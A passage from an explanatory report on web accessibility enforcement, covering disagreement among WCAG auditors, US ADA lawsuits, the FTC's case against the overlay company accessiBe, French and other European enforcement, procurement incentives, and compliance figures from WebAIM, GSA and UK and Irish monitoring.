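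*The State of Accessibility 2025* (2025), a March presentation by Deque, announced AI agents that would run Deque's guided tests, in which the tester answers questions about a page. It also promised new automated rules that would find up to 10 percent more issues by volume without adding false positives. These were product plans, not measurements of how accurately a model judges pages.

Measuring that accuracy requires a reliable set of correct answers, which a single expert cannot provide. In the largest of the studies described below, experienced testers differed from the majority of their peers on about 29 percent of verdicts. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would therefore seem to be wrong on nearly three in ten when scored against one of those testers. A page with planted failures is a fairer test, provided it also has plenty of correct content that the model could wrongly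 fail. A model's consistency doesn't show that it is accurate, because it can give the same wrong answer every time.

### How often experts disagree

Detlev Fischer, a professional tester, ran a small experiment on the criterion for text alternatives. He showed members of a W3C task force a picture of President Clinton with a range of text alternatives and asked whether each passed or failed. Fischer (2016) told the WCAG working group that the task force members agreed on the clear cases but didn't agree at all on many of the flawed texts, such as those that were too short, too long or partly incorrect.

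The most detailed evidence comes from *Is accessibility conformance an elusive property?* (Brajnik, Yilmaz and Harper, 2012), which tested the belief of WCAG's drafters that eight in ten informed evaluators would agree. In the study, 25 experienced evaluators independently checked four web pages against WCAG 2.0. The pages, which differed in layout and complexity, were a Facebook group for fans of *The Godfather*, the film's IMDb page, a Bloomberg news page and a *Scientific American* page on biotechnology.

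Agreement among evaluators averaged between 70 and 75 percent and almost never reached 80 percent. The error rate was about 29 percent. Pooling the findings of two experienced evaluators worked best, but this caught at most 76 percent of the true problems, and 24 percent of the problems they reported were false. A county that paid for two independent expert audits could therefore expect to miss about a quarter of its failures.

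Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues (2016), in *Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations*, explain that the correct verdict in the 2012 study was whichever one most of the experienced evaluators chose. If 71 percent of them choose the most popular verdict, the other 29 percent are wrong by definition, so the agreement figure and the error rate are largely the same finding. A lone expert who noticed a real barrier would also count as wrong if most of the others overlooked it.

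Novices with some training agreed with one another about as much as the experts did, but their verdicts were 6 to 13 percent less accurate. Experience helped most with avoiding false alarms. The pooled findings of two novices included 78 percent of the true problems, slightly more than those of two experts, but 46 percent of the failures the novices reported were false. An organisation that relied on novices would waste much of its repair budget on pages that already met the criteria.

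About 72 percent of the novices gave the most common verdict on a typical criterion, but two novices picked at random agreed only 54 percent of the time. The second figure is closer to what happens in a dispute, when each side hires one tester.

An earlier study with different testers had similar results. Brajnik, Yilmaz and Harper (2010), in *Testability and validity of WCAG 2.0*, compared 22 experts with 27 non-experts, again on four pages. About half the criteria fell short of 80 percent agreement.

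| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 20% | 42% |
| True problems missed | 32% | 49% |

The researchers used only four pages and limited their conclusion to pages like those. They chose fairly complex pages, so testers would probably agree more about a plain page of text. But the two studies involved 47 experts in total, and neither supports the drafters' forecast for WCAG as a whole.

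### The chance of a clean report

A small error rate on each criterion adds up across a whole audit. Suppose a site meets all 50 criteria in WCAG 2.1 at Levels A and AA, and a tester has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly failing each one. The chance of a clean report is then 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. On average, the report will list 2.5 failures that don't exist.

| Chance of a false fail on each criterion | Chance of a clean report |
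|---|---|
| 1% | 61% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

The 5 percent is an illustration. The false-positive rates in Brajnik's studies can't replace it, because they are shares of the failures that testers reported, not of the criteria that a page met. Real errors also aren't independent. A strict tester tends to be strict about many criteria at once, so false fails cluster in some reports. For the same average error rate, a clean report is therefore more likely than the table suggests.

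A second tester can make the problem better or worse, depending on how the county combines the results. If it accepts every failure that either tester reports, a perfect site's chance of a clean report falls from 8 percent to 0.6 percent. If it accepts only the failures that both report, the chance rises to 88 percent. But if each tester catches a real failure 70 percent of the time, both will catch it only 49 percent of the time, so the county would overlook about half of its real failures.

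A law that demanded a clean report from every site would therefore penalise some good sites and give owners a reason to hire lenient testers. Likewise, a vendor's report with fifty entries of "Supports" is more likely to result from superficial testing than from an excellent product.

### Large sites that keep changing

W3C's 2020 draft on conformance explains why an all-or-nothing standard works poorly for large sites, even when testers make no mistakes. A site conforms only if all its pages do. Suppose a site has 10,000 pages and each has a 99.9 percent chance of conforming, independently of the others. On average, ten pages will fail, and the chance that the whole site conforms is about 1 in 22,000.

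The draft describes four difficulties:

- Many criteria need human judgement, and people can't review pages as fast as a large site publishes them.
- A site may build each page from the visitor's location, preferences and device, so testers can't check every version.
- Customers, advertisers and other outsiders add content that the owner doesn't fully control.
- Some criteria are hard to apply to software and documents that aren't web pages, and testing programs for these vary widely.

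WCAG already gives site owners two options for third-party content. They can monitor it and repair failures within two business days, or they can publish a statement of partial conformance if the page would conform without it. W3C didn't think either option solved the problem. A busy page can change hundreds of times in two days, and visitors who read a statement of partial conformance still face the barrier.

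Amazon employees wrote the draft, and Amazon has an obvious interest in how the standard treats enormous sites. The draft nevertheless accepts that failures to conform are likely to be barriers for disabled people, and says that the difficulties don't invalidate the criteria. It also suggests ways to prevent failures. For example, a shop can use a few page templates that experts have checked thoroughly, and take its product pictures from a library that already has good text alternatives. A site can ask users to describe a photograph when they upload it, although some will type filler text to get past the question.

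### Shared rules and second opinions

Testers sometimes disagree because they check the same criterion in different ways. In the 2016 study, some used browsers that highlighted the selected link differently. Others disagreed about whether a criterion on moving content applied to banner advertisements, and some looked at only one page when they needed to compare several. Clearer instructions could resolve many of these disagreements.

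W3C published a common format for test instructions, the Accessibility Conformance Testing (ACT) Rules Format, in 2019. Each rule specifies which parts of a page it applies to and what must be true of them, and includes examples that should pass or fail. Two companies can build tools that follow the same rule and use the examples to check that the tools agree. Where a test can't be automated, rule writers produce a procedure for human testers, which makes their work more consistent.

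In *Measuring and Comparing the Reliability of the Structured Walkthrough Evaluation Method*, Bailey, Pearson and Gkatzidou tested step-by-step instructions on the home pages of two British gym chains. Their method has 48 checks, each with an explanation, a procedure and a video demonstration. Reliability was 76 percent for six practitioners with more than ten years' experience and 65 percent for 28 students. The practitioners' result is only slightly better than the agreement in the 2012 study, which used different pages, so it is weak evidence that instructions help experts. In Fischer's experience, testers who worked from the same checkpoints with detailed rating instructions still disagreed frequently.

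Testers can also confer. W3C strongly recommended review teams in an early draft of its audit method, *Website Accessibility Conformance Evaluation Methodology 1.0* (2012). The 2026 version says only that combining different evaluators' expertise may sometimes be necessary or beneficial.

The 2016 study tested this with 20 students. Each first checked a page alone against the 38 criteria at Levels A and AA of WCAG 2.0, then met a randomly assigned partner to agree on joint verdicts. The pairs found 8 percent more of the true problems but still missed 35 percent of them, and their overall accuracy rose only from 59.2 to 60.0 percent. In the 2012 study, the researchers merged the lists of pairs of novices who never met, and the merged lists missed only 22 percent of the true problems.

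These were different groups of students, so the comparison is rough, but the gap has a simple explanation. A merged list keeps everything that either person found, while a pair that has to agree may drop a correct finding. Discussion is therefore more useful after both testers have written down their results. In Germany's national test procedure, the BITV-Test, two testers grade a page separately on a five-point scale and then resolve their differences. Brajnik and colleagues noted that its supporters claimed better accuracy and reliability but gave no evidence. In the Accessibility Internet Rally, an American design competition, a more experienced judge corrects the scores when two reviewers are more than 15 points apart.

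### Severity ratings and narrower claims

Testers sometimes agree that a fault exists but disagree about how much it matters. Fischer gives the example of a sponsor's logo at the bottom of a page with an unclear text alternative. One tester passes the page anyway, while another fails the whole page because of it. With a severity rating, both could record it as a minor fault, and the county would know to repair the booking form before the logo.

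Severity is also a matter of judgement, and it depends on who is using the page and why. In its audit method, W3C allows testers to combine ratings into a single score but warns that scores can mislead, because no known metric is reliable, accurate and practical enough. It asks anyone who gives a score to explain how they calculated it. The page's owner can act on a list of faults and their severity, though such a list is harder to put on a dashboard than a score.

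Owners can also claim less. People sometimes say that a site "substantially conforms" to WCAG, but W3C's 2020 draft points out that the phrase has no official definition. The 2026 method offers a more precise alternative, an evaluation statement. An owner may publish one if every page in the sample met the chosen level, or if the only failures came from third-party content or languages that assistive technology doesn't support well. The statement must give:

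- the date and the version of WCAG
- the conformance level
- the part of the product it covers
- the technologies the product relies on
- the browsers and assistive technologies it should work with.

The owner must also commit to keeping the statement accurate. If the county adds the list of pages the auditor tested, another tester can check the same pages in the same way. Hidde, a co-editor of the method, writes that the method is the most common basis for accessibility reports in the Netherlands, where a government dashboard collects them.

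Even a careful statement goes out of date as the site changes. For repeat audits, W3C suggests keeping about half of the old sample, so that the results are comparable, and replacing the rest. The county's second audit would then include new random pages, which would give it another small chance of including the poster.

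## Who enforces the rules: lawsuits, regulators and purchasing

An auditor can tell a county that its poster fails criterion 1.1.1 but cannot make the county fix it. Private plaintiffs, regulators and purchasers can all make it expensive to ignore such failures. They find failures in different ways, and website owners respond differently to each of them.

| | US private lawsuits | European regulators | Purchasers |
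|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the failure | Disabled users and their lawyers | Officials, often after a complaint or a company's own admission | The buyer's staff, if they check |
| Who pays for enforcement | The plaintiff's lawyer at first, then usually the defendant | Taxpayers | The buyer |
| What follows | A settlement or, less often, a court order | An order to repair, then possibly a fine | A lost sale or a repair clause in the contract |
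| What it rewards | Settling quickly | Answering letters and showing progress | Honest reports if buyers test them, optimistic ones if they don't |

### Why American lawsuits end quickly

A blind customer who wins a federal case under Title III of the ADA generally gets an injunction ordering the business to repair its website, plus lawyers' fees, but no damages. Few lawyers could afford to take these cases without the fees. Some state laws also award the plaintiff money, as California's did for Guillermo Robles in the Domino's case.

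In *Buckhannon*, a 2001 case that included an ADA claim, the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't recover attorney's fees merely because their lawsuit prompted the defendant to change its conduct voluntarily. A shop that repairs its site before any judgment may therefore owe the plaintiff nothing. This gives the plaintiff's lawyer a strong reason to settle while the case is pending and to include the fee in the agreement.

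The shop usually wants to settle as well. Suppose a full defence would cost $40,000 and the plaintiff will accept $10,000. Even a shop that is certain of winning saves $30,000 by paying, because successful defendants rarely recover their own fees. The shop also can't end the case early by proving that it met an official standard, because there isn't one for businesses. Business Law Today's *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA* reports that companies want the certainty of a standard, which only the Department of Justice can provide.

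A shop that settles may promise to repair its website. But the plaintiff's lawyer has normally been paid by the time anyone could check the repairs, and if the terms are confidential, other customers don't know what the shop promised. In 2008, the National Federation of the Blind negotiated the right to monitor Target's website. A lone plaintiff suing a small shop has less leverage to negotiate monitoring and less reason to spend years doing it.

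### How many suits, and who files them

Launey and Vu (2026) counted 3,117 website accessibility suits in federal courts in 2025. That was 27 percent more than in 2024 and close to the 2022 peak of 3,255. Their count for 2017 was 814. Both are lawyers at Seyfarth, a firm that defends businesses in these cases. They search case descriptions for keywords and remove irrelevant results by hand, so they may miss some suits.

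Their total also leaves out state courts and demand letters, in which a lawyer asks for a settlement without filing anything. UsableNet (2025), which sells accessibility services, included several state courts and found 2,019 suits in the first half of 2025. Seyfarth's federal figures for the same six months add up to 1,574.

The number of lawsuits depends as much on where plaintiffs can sue as on how accessible websites are. New York's federal courts received 1,021 of the 2025 suits and Florida's received 961, while California's received four. Launey and Vu attribute the difference between New York and California mainly to the fact that most New York federal judges consider online-only businesses covered by the ADA, while California's appeals courts do not. New York's federal judges have begun to demand more evidence that a plaintiff meant to use the website, so many plaintiffs now file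 in state courts instead.

Filings in 2025 ranged from 219 to 319 a month, few enough that a handful of lawyers can change the totals noticeably. Seyfarth attributed the 2024 federal total in significant part to a single law firm, and Launey and Vu think lawyers new to the field probably drove the increase in 2025. Many of the suits come from people who sue repeatedly, which is easy because they can find a barrier without leaving home.

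### The argument over serial plaintiffs

Critics see the repeat filings as a business. A few law firms can reuse the same complaint against hundreds of shops, and they profit from every settlement that costs the shop less than a defence, whether or not the site improves. Level Access, which sells accessibility services, finds that plaintiffs sue small businesses as often as large ones. After paying its own lawyers and the plaintiff's, a small shop may have less money left for repairs.

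Missouri, Utah and Georgia have passed laws against abusive filings. Vu, Launey and Ryan report that the Missouri law, in force since 28 August 2026, gives residents and the state's attorney general a new way to fight abusive website suits. Plaintiffs filed 86 federal suits in Missouri in 2025.

Judges disagree about whether someone who checks websites for violations can sue. The New York judge who ruled against the blind man looking for Brazilian leather called him "merely a 'tester'". The same month, a Florida court accepted another blind tester's case. According to Nakata, courts in that region require little more than a plaintiff's statement that he intends to return soon.

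Suing repeatedly doesn't make someone's complaints false. A person who depends on a screen reader can encounter the same unlabelled button in hundreds of online shops, and most people who encounter it will never sue. American civil rights groups have long used testers to expose landlords who turn away Black tenants, and in 1982 the Supreme Court allowed one such tester to sue even though she wasn't looking for a flat.

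Disabled customers also have few alternatives to suing. The Department of Justice can pursue only a small number of companies. UsableNet, which profits from companies' fear of being sued, describes private plaintiffs as stepping in when federal enforcement slows. The point is still hard to dispute, because if a state stops serial plaintiffs without creating a regulator, nobody enforces the rules against most shops.

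A law could give owners time to repair a site before anyone can sue, which would move money from lawyers to developers, but owners could then safely do nothing until a demand letter arrived. Making part of the lawyer's fee depend on an independent test a few months after the settlement would address the problem more directly. The tests would also show how many of the sued websites became usable, a figure this argument lacks.

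### Overlays, or compliance for one line of code

The threat of a lawsuit also created a market for overlays, or widgets. An overlay is a script that a website owner adds to a site, often by pasting in a single line of code. It runs in each visitor's browser and changes the copy of the page there, not the owner's files. It usually adds a button that opens a menu for larger text or stronger contrast. Some overlays also try to repair the page's code by guessing the names of form fields and writing text alternatives for pictures.

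Some of these changes can help. A script can darken pale text, and a current AI model could read the clinic's opening hours from the county's poster. But people who need larger text or a screen reader have generally set up their own tools already, and an overlay can interfere with them. A script that guesses a field's name wrongly may also do more harm than one that leaves it blank, because the user has no reason to suspect a mistake.

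In a 2021 WebAIM survey of people who work in web accessibility, 72 percent of disabled respondents rated overlays as not very or not at all effective, and 2.4 percent rated them very effective. Many respondents sell services that compete with overlays, so the survey isn't neutral, though disabled respondents rated overlays lower than the others did. That year the National Federation of the Blind also dropped accessiBe, one of the best-known overlay companies, as a sponsor of its convention.

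Overlays didn't reliably prevent lawsuits either. In 2021 a blind customer sued Eyebobs, an online seller of glasses that used accessiBe's product, and the company settled. The payroll company ADP also settled with LightHouse for the Blind, a San Francisco organisation, and their agreement stated that overlays such as accessiBe's would not be enough to make ADP's products accessible.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a case against accessiBe in January 2025. The company had advertised that its AI-powered widget could make any website conform to WCAG. According to the FTC's complaint, the widget left basic parts of customers' sites, such as menus, headings, tables and images, inaccessible. The FTC also accused accessiBe of presenting articles and reviews as independent without disclosing its connections to the writers. The company agreed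 to pay $1 million and to stop claiming without evidence that its automated products could make a site conform. The FTC made the settlement order final in April.

The FTC brought this case under the ordinary rule against deceiving customers, so it didn't need an accessibility law. WCAG made the deception much easier to prove. "We make your site friendlier" would have been hard to disprove, but a claim to meet a list of pass-or-fail criteria is false if a tester finds images without text alternatives. The case protected the businesses that bought the widget, but it didn't fix their sites for blind visitors.

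European authorities have reached similar conclusions about particular sites and audits. A Finnish retailer told the regulator Traficom that an application on its site let people browse the site accessibly. According to the Nordic Accessibility Community Group, Traficom reported in September 2026 that it had found problems the application couldn't fix and that the retailer was still responsible for them. In Germany, according to an article cited by LFLegal, BIK doesn't certify websites that use overlays. BIK is an accessibility organisation whose audit methods regulators respect, according to the same article.

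Criticising these products can be expensive. Facil'iti, a French overlay company, took the accessibility firm Koena to court over tweets about its product. Koena's 43-page pleading (2023) argued that this was a defamation case, which a commercial court had no power to hear. Whatever the merits, the prospect of preparing such a defence may deter a small firm from publishing its test results.

### Two French supermarkets, two rulings

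In Europe, associations, rather than individual customers, have brought the most important court cases so far. Level Access says four disability organisations began them, but the press release of 7 July 2025, which LFLegal quotes, names two, apiDV and Droit Pluriel, with support from the legal collective Intérêt à Agir. The associations sent formal notices to the retailers Auchan, Carrefour, E.Leclerc and Picard, and went to court in November when the responses fell short.

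According to Silktide, which sells website-testing software, the plaintiffs asked visually impaired shoppers about their experiences, assembled a committee of blind and partially sighted testers, and chose four of the worst sites they found. They then used a fast-track procedure. Otto Sleeking, a lawyer quoted in Deque's *Early signs of EAA enforcement across Europe*, pointed out that plaintiffs can do this when they want compliance rather than damages. An American plaintiff's lawyer, who depends on a fee from the defendant, has less freedom to choose the worst sites over those whose owners are most likely to pay.

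On 5 May 2026 a court in Lille accepted that the website was not accessible but dismissed the case against Auchan because of a conflict between two French laws. A disability law of 2005, extended to private companies in 2018, covers only those with more than €250 million in annual turnover. A newer article in the Consumer Code puts the European Accessibility Act into French law and exempts only microenterprises, but this article applies "without prejudice to" the older law.

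The judge read those words as keeping the €250 million threshold. The associations had sued Auchan's online subsidiary, which had a turnover of €144 million in 2024, so the subsidiary had no duty under this reading.

The law firm BCLP thinks the judge had better options. BCLP's *Understanding French Website Accessibility Laws* (2026) suggests that "without prejudice to" could mean only that the older law still applies where it goes further than the newer one, since the older law covers some kinds of website that the European Act does not. The judge could also have preferred the more recent law or the more specific one, and EU law requires national courts to interpret their own law in line with a directive as far as possible.

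This criticism is persuasive because the Lille court's reading would exempt most medium-sized French web shops from a directive written to cover them. The associations appealed to the court in Douai, which could ask the EU's Court of Justice to settle the question.

Carrefour is far above the threshold and didn't dispute that it had a duty. It argued that its site was accessible enough. Its own audit showed 71.21 percent conformity, and it said the court should consider only whether disabled people could actually use the service. On 4 June 2026 a court in Caen rejected that argument. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the court held that it had to examine each criterion separately and that a shopping site "cannot be merely a little accessible".

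The court gave Carrefour six months to make its website and app fully accessible, with a penalty of €500 for each day of delay after that. It also awarded the associations €10,000 in provisional damages. It refused to suspend the site in the meantime, because that would have shut out every other customer too.

The Caen court's approach of checking each criterion is almost the opposite of the Ninth Circuit's in the Domino's case, where liability depended on whether blind customers could enjoy what the company sold. Checking each criterion is more predictable for a company and harder to evade. But "fully accessible" requires that testers find no failures, and testers often disagree. Carrefour and the associations could easily each hire a competent auditor and get different results. If the six months run from the date of the order, they ended on 4 December 2026.

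The penalty is also small. A full year of delay would cost €182,500, less than the $250,000 Winn-Dixie expected to pay for its repairs. Carrefour's worldwide turnover is about €90 billion. The order will probably influence large retailers more through publicity and the prospect of further court orders than through the penalty itself.

### Regulators prefer letters to fines

Norway imposed a larger daily penalty, 50,000 kroner (roughly €4,500), over a public health portal called HelsaMi. The authority inspected the service and issued a formal decision listing its breaches, with the penalty to run until the owner fixed them. Davis (2026), in *The European Accessibility Act, 15 Months In*, points out that the penalty was imposed under public-sector rules, not the Accessibility Act. A penalty that grows every day gives the owner a reason to finish quickly, but when the owner is a public body,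 the money comes from the same public funds that pay for its services.

The first fines under the Accessibility Act may have come from Czechia, but the regulator's own releases don't confirm it. Level Access writes that on 12 August 2026 the Czech Trade Inspection Authority reported fines of €800 to €1,000 for four companies without accessibility statements. The release of that date, by Česká obchodní inspekce (2026), as the authority is called in Czech, gives these figures for the second quarter:

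- 47 checks of online shops' accessibility, with breaches in 10
- 159 fines under all the laws it enforces, worth 4,878,500 crowns in total.

The release doesn't attribute any of the 159 fines to accessibility. The previous release, Česká obchodní inspekce's *Cílené kontroly internetového prodeje odhalily v prvním čtvrtletí nedostatky* (2026), reported six accessibility breaches and said inspectors dealt with most of them by ordering repairs. The four fines could still be among the 159, since their size would be typical, but the authority hasn't identified them, so they remain unconfirmed.

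The same authority refused an October 2025 freedom-of-information request asking which technical standard it would treat as binding (Česká obchodní inspekce, 2025). Shops that want to comply need that information more than a warning about fines.

Other countries have mostly avoided penalties. Austria had opened 84 proceedings by June 2026 without imposing a penalty. Italy starts with a cooperative phase and moves to sanctions only if a company misses its deadlines. According to the Nordic group's minutes for June, Denmark and Finland didn't want to be the first to fine anyone.

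This patience makes sense in the first year of a law, when many companies are willing to improve but don't know how. It has less effect on companies that have weighed the risk of being fined. The Nordic minutes for October mention an unnamed European bank that did so and decided to accept fines instead of working on accessibility.

In Sweden, a company's chance of being checked is low. A study for the Swedish law identified 7,715 e-commerce companies that the law would affect, and by March 2026 the regulator was supervising 39 sites, or about one in 200. If a regulator checked that share of companies each year and fined every offender €100,000, the maximum in Germany, ignoring the law would cost a company an average of €500 a year. Large retailers are much more likely to be checked, because regulators look at them first, but a medium-sized shop that considers only fines has little reason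 to comply.

Regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them, but they treat admissions differently. In Germany, companies that reported accessibility failures in 2025 are now receiving follow-up questions, according to Taylor Wessing. Companies that reported nothing may not have heard from the authority at all. The Dutch consumer authority, ACM, asked selected businesses to comply or report their failures, preferably with a plan for fixing them. AbilityNet's *EAA monitoring* reports that ACM then began monitoring those that didn't reply. The Dutch method is better because it discourages companies from staying silent.

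ACM also tested whether people could place an order with assistive technology. With the help of disabled people, it checked about 100 of the largest Dutch web shops, and it published the results in March 2026. Ordering was impossible on 61 percent of the shops, according to Kosbab (2026), in *The Dutch regulator tested whether people could buy something*. The problems included an order button that didn't respond to the keyboard and a puzzle, meant to prove that the visitor was human, that some people couldn't solve.

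A test like this finds the failures that cause people the most trouble, and a retailer can't answer a failed test by citing a score of 71 percent. It still misses some problems, because a shopper may be able to place an order without being able to read the ingredients. Germany's authority plans to screen websites with automated tools, which can cover many more sites but will miss pictures with useless text alternatives. A sensible regulator would use automated screening to choose which sites to examine and then ask people to try to buy something on them.

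Germany also allows competitors and consumer associations to take companies to court. Within weeks of the German accessibility law taking effect, law firms began sending warning letters to online shops, so Europe may have its own dispute about serial enforcement.

### Purchasers and the report nobody checks

Davis writes that software companies often first felt pressure from the Accessibility Act when a customer's legal or purchasing team asked for proof of compliance. The customer can refuse to buy without proving in court that the product breaks the law. It can also sign a contract that sets a deadline for each repair and withholds part of the price until the vendor makes the repair.

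The threat works only if the buyer might find out that the proof is false. Suppose a company is bidding to supply a county's parking app. Making the app accessible would cost $200,000, and the contract would bring in $1 million of profit before that expense. The company could do the work, or leave the app alone and mark every line of its conformance report "Supports". If the county checks the report, it will find that the claims are false and reject the bid.

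Let *p* be the chance that the county checks. A false report then costs the company *p* × $1 million on average, while doing the repairs costs $200,000, so the repairs are cheaper only if *p* is above 20 percent. If the county never checks, the company gains nothing by doing the repairs, and it may even lose the contract to a competitor that skipped them and can offer a lower price.

Collecting reports without reading them can therefore be worse than not asking for them. A vendor that admits "screen readers do not announce the remaining parking time" looks worse than one that never tested with a screen reader. After losing a few bids this way, an honest vendor will learn to disclose fewer problems.

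A buyer can easily reach a 20 percent chance of a check. The county doesn't need to audit every product, because its staff can try out a finalist's app with a screen reader in an afternoon. Regulators have thousands of websites to supervise and can't come close to that rate. Losing a $1 million contract is also a larger threat to a vendor than most of the fines regulators can impose.

But the people who choose software are rarely the people it excludes. A sighted purchasing officer will not notice during a sales presentation that a button has no label for screen readers, and a department in a hurry may accept a promise to fix the problem in the next version. Small towns often have no one who can run even a simple accessibility test. Local governments could share results, so that when one county tests an app with a screen reader, every other county considering the app can use the findings.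 According to Level Access, France's Court of Auditors has recommended model accessibility clauses for public contracts, which would also reduce duplicated work.

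## What the rules achieved: compliance rates and users' experience

Most home pages still fail WCAG, more than 25 years after W3C published the first version. The longest-running evidence comes from the WebAIM Million, a yearly automated check of the home pages of a million popular websites. It detected failures on 97.8 percent of them in 2019, 94.8 percent in 2025 and 95.9 percent in 2026.

### A million home pages

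WebAIM's testing program, WAVE, examines each page after scripts have run and styles have been applied, so it checks roughly what a visitor would get. WebAIM (2025) says it counts only barriers that noticeably affect users and very probably violate a Level A or AA criterion, so false alarms should be rare. But automated testing misses many kinds of failure, so the true failure rate is certainly higher than the measured one.

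*This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) lists the failure rate for every year. The error counts below come from that article and from WebAIM's reports (2022, 2023, 2025).

| Year | Home pages with detected failures | Errors per page |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 97.4% | 51.4 |
| 2022 | 96.8% | 50.8 |
| 2023 | 96.3% | 50.0 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 |

Progress before the latest result was uneven. The failure rate also rose in 2020, to 98.1 percent, and errors per page rose more in 2024 than in 2026. *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026), an article by the web agency Agiledrop, nevertheless describes the latest result as a clear reversal after six straight years of improvement.

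Ott, a web consultant, suspects that a statistician would call the latest change in the failure rate, 1.1 percentage points, normal variation. Chance alone would hardly ever produce a change that large across a million pages, but the list of sites changes too. Göbbels, van Wessel and de Vries report in *Access Denied* that WebAIM drew its 2022 list from three website rankings and was using a different ranking by 2025. Each survey therefore covers partly different websites, and a change of one point in either direction is weak evidence of whether any particular site improved.

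The failure rate is also a crude measure, because one low-contrast caption is enough to fail a page. In 2025 WebAIM found errors on 4.1 percent of page elements, the pieces of code that make up a page, and the average page had 1,257 elements. Suppose developers removed 95 percent of these errors and the rest were spread at random. The error rate would fall to 0.205 percent, but the chance of at least one error on an average page would still be 1 − 0.99795^1257, or about 92 percent. Real errors cluster on bad pages, so the failure rate would fall further, but it would still understate the improvement. The number of errors per page is more informative, and it has barely changed since 2021.

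### Six common mistakes

Six types of error make up 96 percent of everything WAVE detects.

| Error | Home pages affected in 2025 | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | 79.1% | People with low vision struggle to read it |
| Missing text alternative | 55.5% | A screen reader has no description to read out |
| Missing form label | 48.2% | A screen reader user lands in a field with no name |
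| Empty link | 45.4% | A screen reader user hears "link" but not where it goes |
| Empty button | 29.6% | A screen reader user can't tell what the button does |
| Missing document language | 15.8% | A screen reader may use the wrong pronunciation |

This is partly a result of the method, because WAVE finds only what a program can detect. Testers who also check by hand find a wider range of problems. The Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) reports that 77 percent of the websites in its quick tests had low-contrast text, and that on almost as many, keyboard users couldn't always see which link or button they had reached. The six errors account for 96 percent of what WAVE can find, but a much smaller share of what stops disabled people from using a site.

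The other reason is that the same error repeats across a page. A designer who chooses one pale grey for a menu's text creates an error in every item on it. The average home page in 2025 had 29.6 pieces of low-contrast text and 11 images without text alternatives, which together made up four-fifths of its 51 errors.

These mistakes are also easy for sighted people to miss. An empty link is often just an icon, such as a magnifying glass, which looks complete on the screen. Even where text alternatives existed, WebAIM judged 13.4 percent of them questionable or repetitive, for example because they consisted of a file name or a word like "image".

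### Websites with a specific legal duty

American government websites do much better than average. Home pages on .gov domains averaged 19.6 errors in 2025. WebAIM's broader government category averaged 37.2, compared with 71.2 for shopping sites. A year later, the broader government average had risen to 42.4, according to GPSJ's *Government websites lead on accessibility, but widespread issues remain* (2026). Retail Focus put shopping sites at 71, so the gap between the two categories narrowed.

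A legal duty is only one possible reason for that lead. Personal finance sites, most of which belong to private companies, averaged 37.7 errors in 2025, nearly the same as government sites. Government sites also have less reason to carry advertising, which is associated with more errors.

Göbbels and colleagues sorted 3,324 Dutch websites from WebAIM's 2022 data by hand into public and private. Dutch law at the time required only public bodies to make their sites accessible. Public home pages averaged 23.6 errors, 56 percent fewer than the 53.6 on private ones. Public pages were also smaller, with an average of 719 elements against 1,185, but page size explains only part of the gap. The average share of elements with errors was still 36 percent lower on public pages, at 3.8 percent against 5.9 percent.

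A website can have fewer accessibility errors than a shopping site and still be far from conformance. US federal agencies have had to follow technical standards under Section 508 since 2001, and the General Services Administration (GSA) now publishes a yearly assessment of how well they comply.

| Fiscal year | Result |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Less than 30% of the most-viewed online content conformed |
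| 2024 | 23% of the most-visited public pages and 20% of intranet pages fully conformed |
| 2025 | Average score of 1.96 out of 5; fewer than half of the most-used items fully conformed |

The earlier results come from FedScoop's *Government not meeting minimum accessibility standards on federal websites, GSA report finds* and Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA's latest Section 508 assessment*, and the latest come from GSA's *FY 2025 Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment*. GSA changed its questions in 2025, so the results from the three years can't be treated as a trend. In March 2026, the U.S. Access Board's *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* said the government "continues to fall short" of its legal obligations.

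The agencies supply these results themselves, and about half of them don't routinely test their technology. GSA's *Findings* adds that agencies testing more of their technology tend to report lower conformance. So an agency, like a vendor, can look better by testing less. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that nearly half the agencies also don't verify that the technology they buy from contractors meets the standards.

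### What happens after a regulator writes

The clearest improvements come after a regulator tells an organisation what is wrong with its website. The UK kept the EU's monitoring methods for several years after Brexit. Between January 2022 and September 2024, the Government Digital Service (GDS) tested 1,203 public websites and 21 apps. Only 10 of the 1,151 websites given a quick test showed no issues, and none of the 52 given a detailed test were fully compliant.

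GDS sent each organisation a report, normally gave it 12 weeks for repairs and then retested the listed faults. After the first retest, 303 of the websites in the quick tests had fixed the faults or had a short-term plan to fix them. GDS kept writing to the others, which more than doubled the number to 640, or about 70 percent of the completed cases.

The quick tests found 26,171 issues. When GDS retested, organisations had fixed 13,882 of them and left 3,693 unfixed, a fix rate of 79 percent. GDS didn't retest the other 8,596, because the page or site had gone or the organisation never replied. The 79 percent therefore leaves out owners who deleted the content instead of fixing it.

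Some organisations hadn't known about their mistakes. In Government Digital Service's *How organisations respond to accessibility monitoring* (2023), Andrew Mitchell of the Northumberland National Park Authority says that the authority's web developers hadn't realised the errors were accessibility problems. An anonymous communications manager says that repairs were already under way but slow, and that the audit sped them up by setting a deadline. The manager's organisation still had to wait for an outside company to schedule the work.

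It is less clear how long the improvement lasts. GDS later retested 47 websites that it had tested in 2020 or 2021. The average number of issues per page fell from 3.3 to 2.0, but 24 sites were referred for possible enforcement at the end of each round. Six sites improved enough to avoid a second referral, while six others were referred only in the second round. The comparison is rough because GDS changed its methods between rounds. GDS also observed that organisations can lose their knowledge of accessibility when staff leave.

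Ireland's monitors run automated tests every week on up to 400 pages and PDFs per site. The National Disability Authority's *Summary of Ireland's Monitoring 2022-2024* (2024) reports that the share of pages without detected errors rose from 22.8 to 58.9 percent between October 2023 and October 2024. The average number of errors per site fell by only 19 percent, from 5,209 to 4,200, and the worst sites still had thousands. Some of the sites in the sample were different in the second year.

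The NDA also followed the same 221 sites from April to September 2024. It told their owners beforehand and encouraged them to fix their critical errors.

| Result after six months | Share of sites |
|---|---|
| Had no critical errors at either date | 12% |
| Removed all or nearly all critical errors | 8% |
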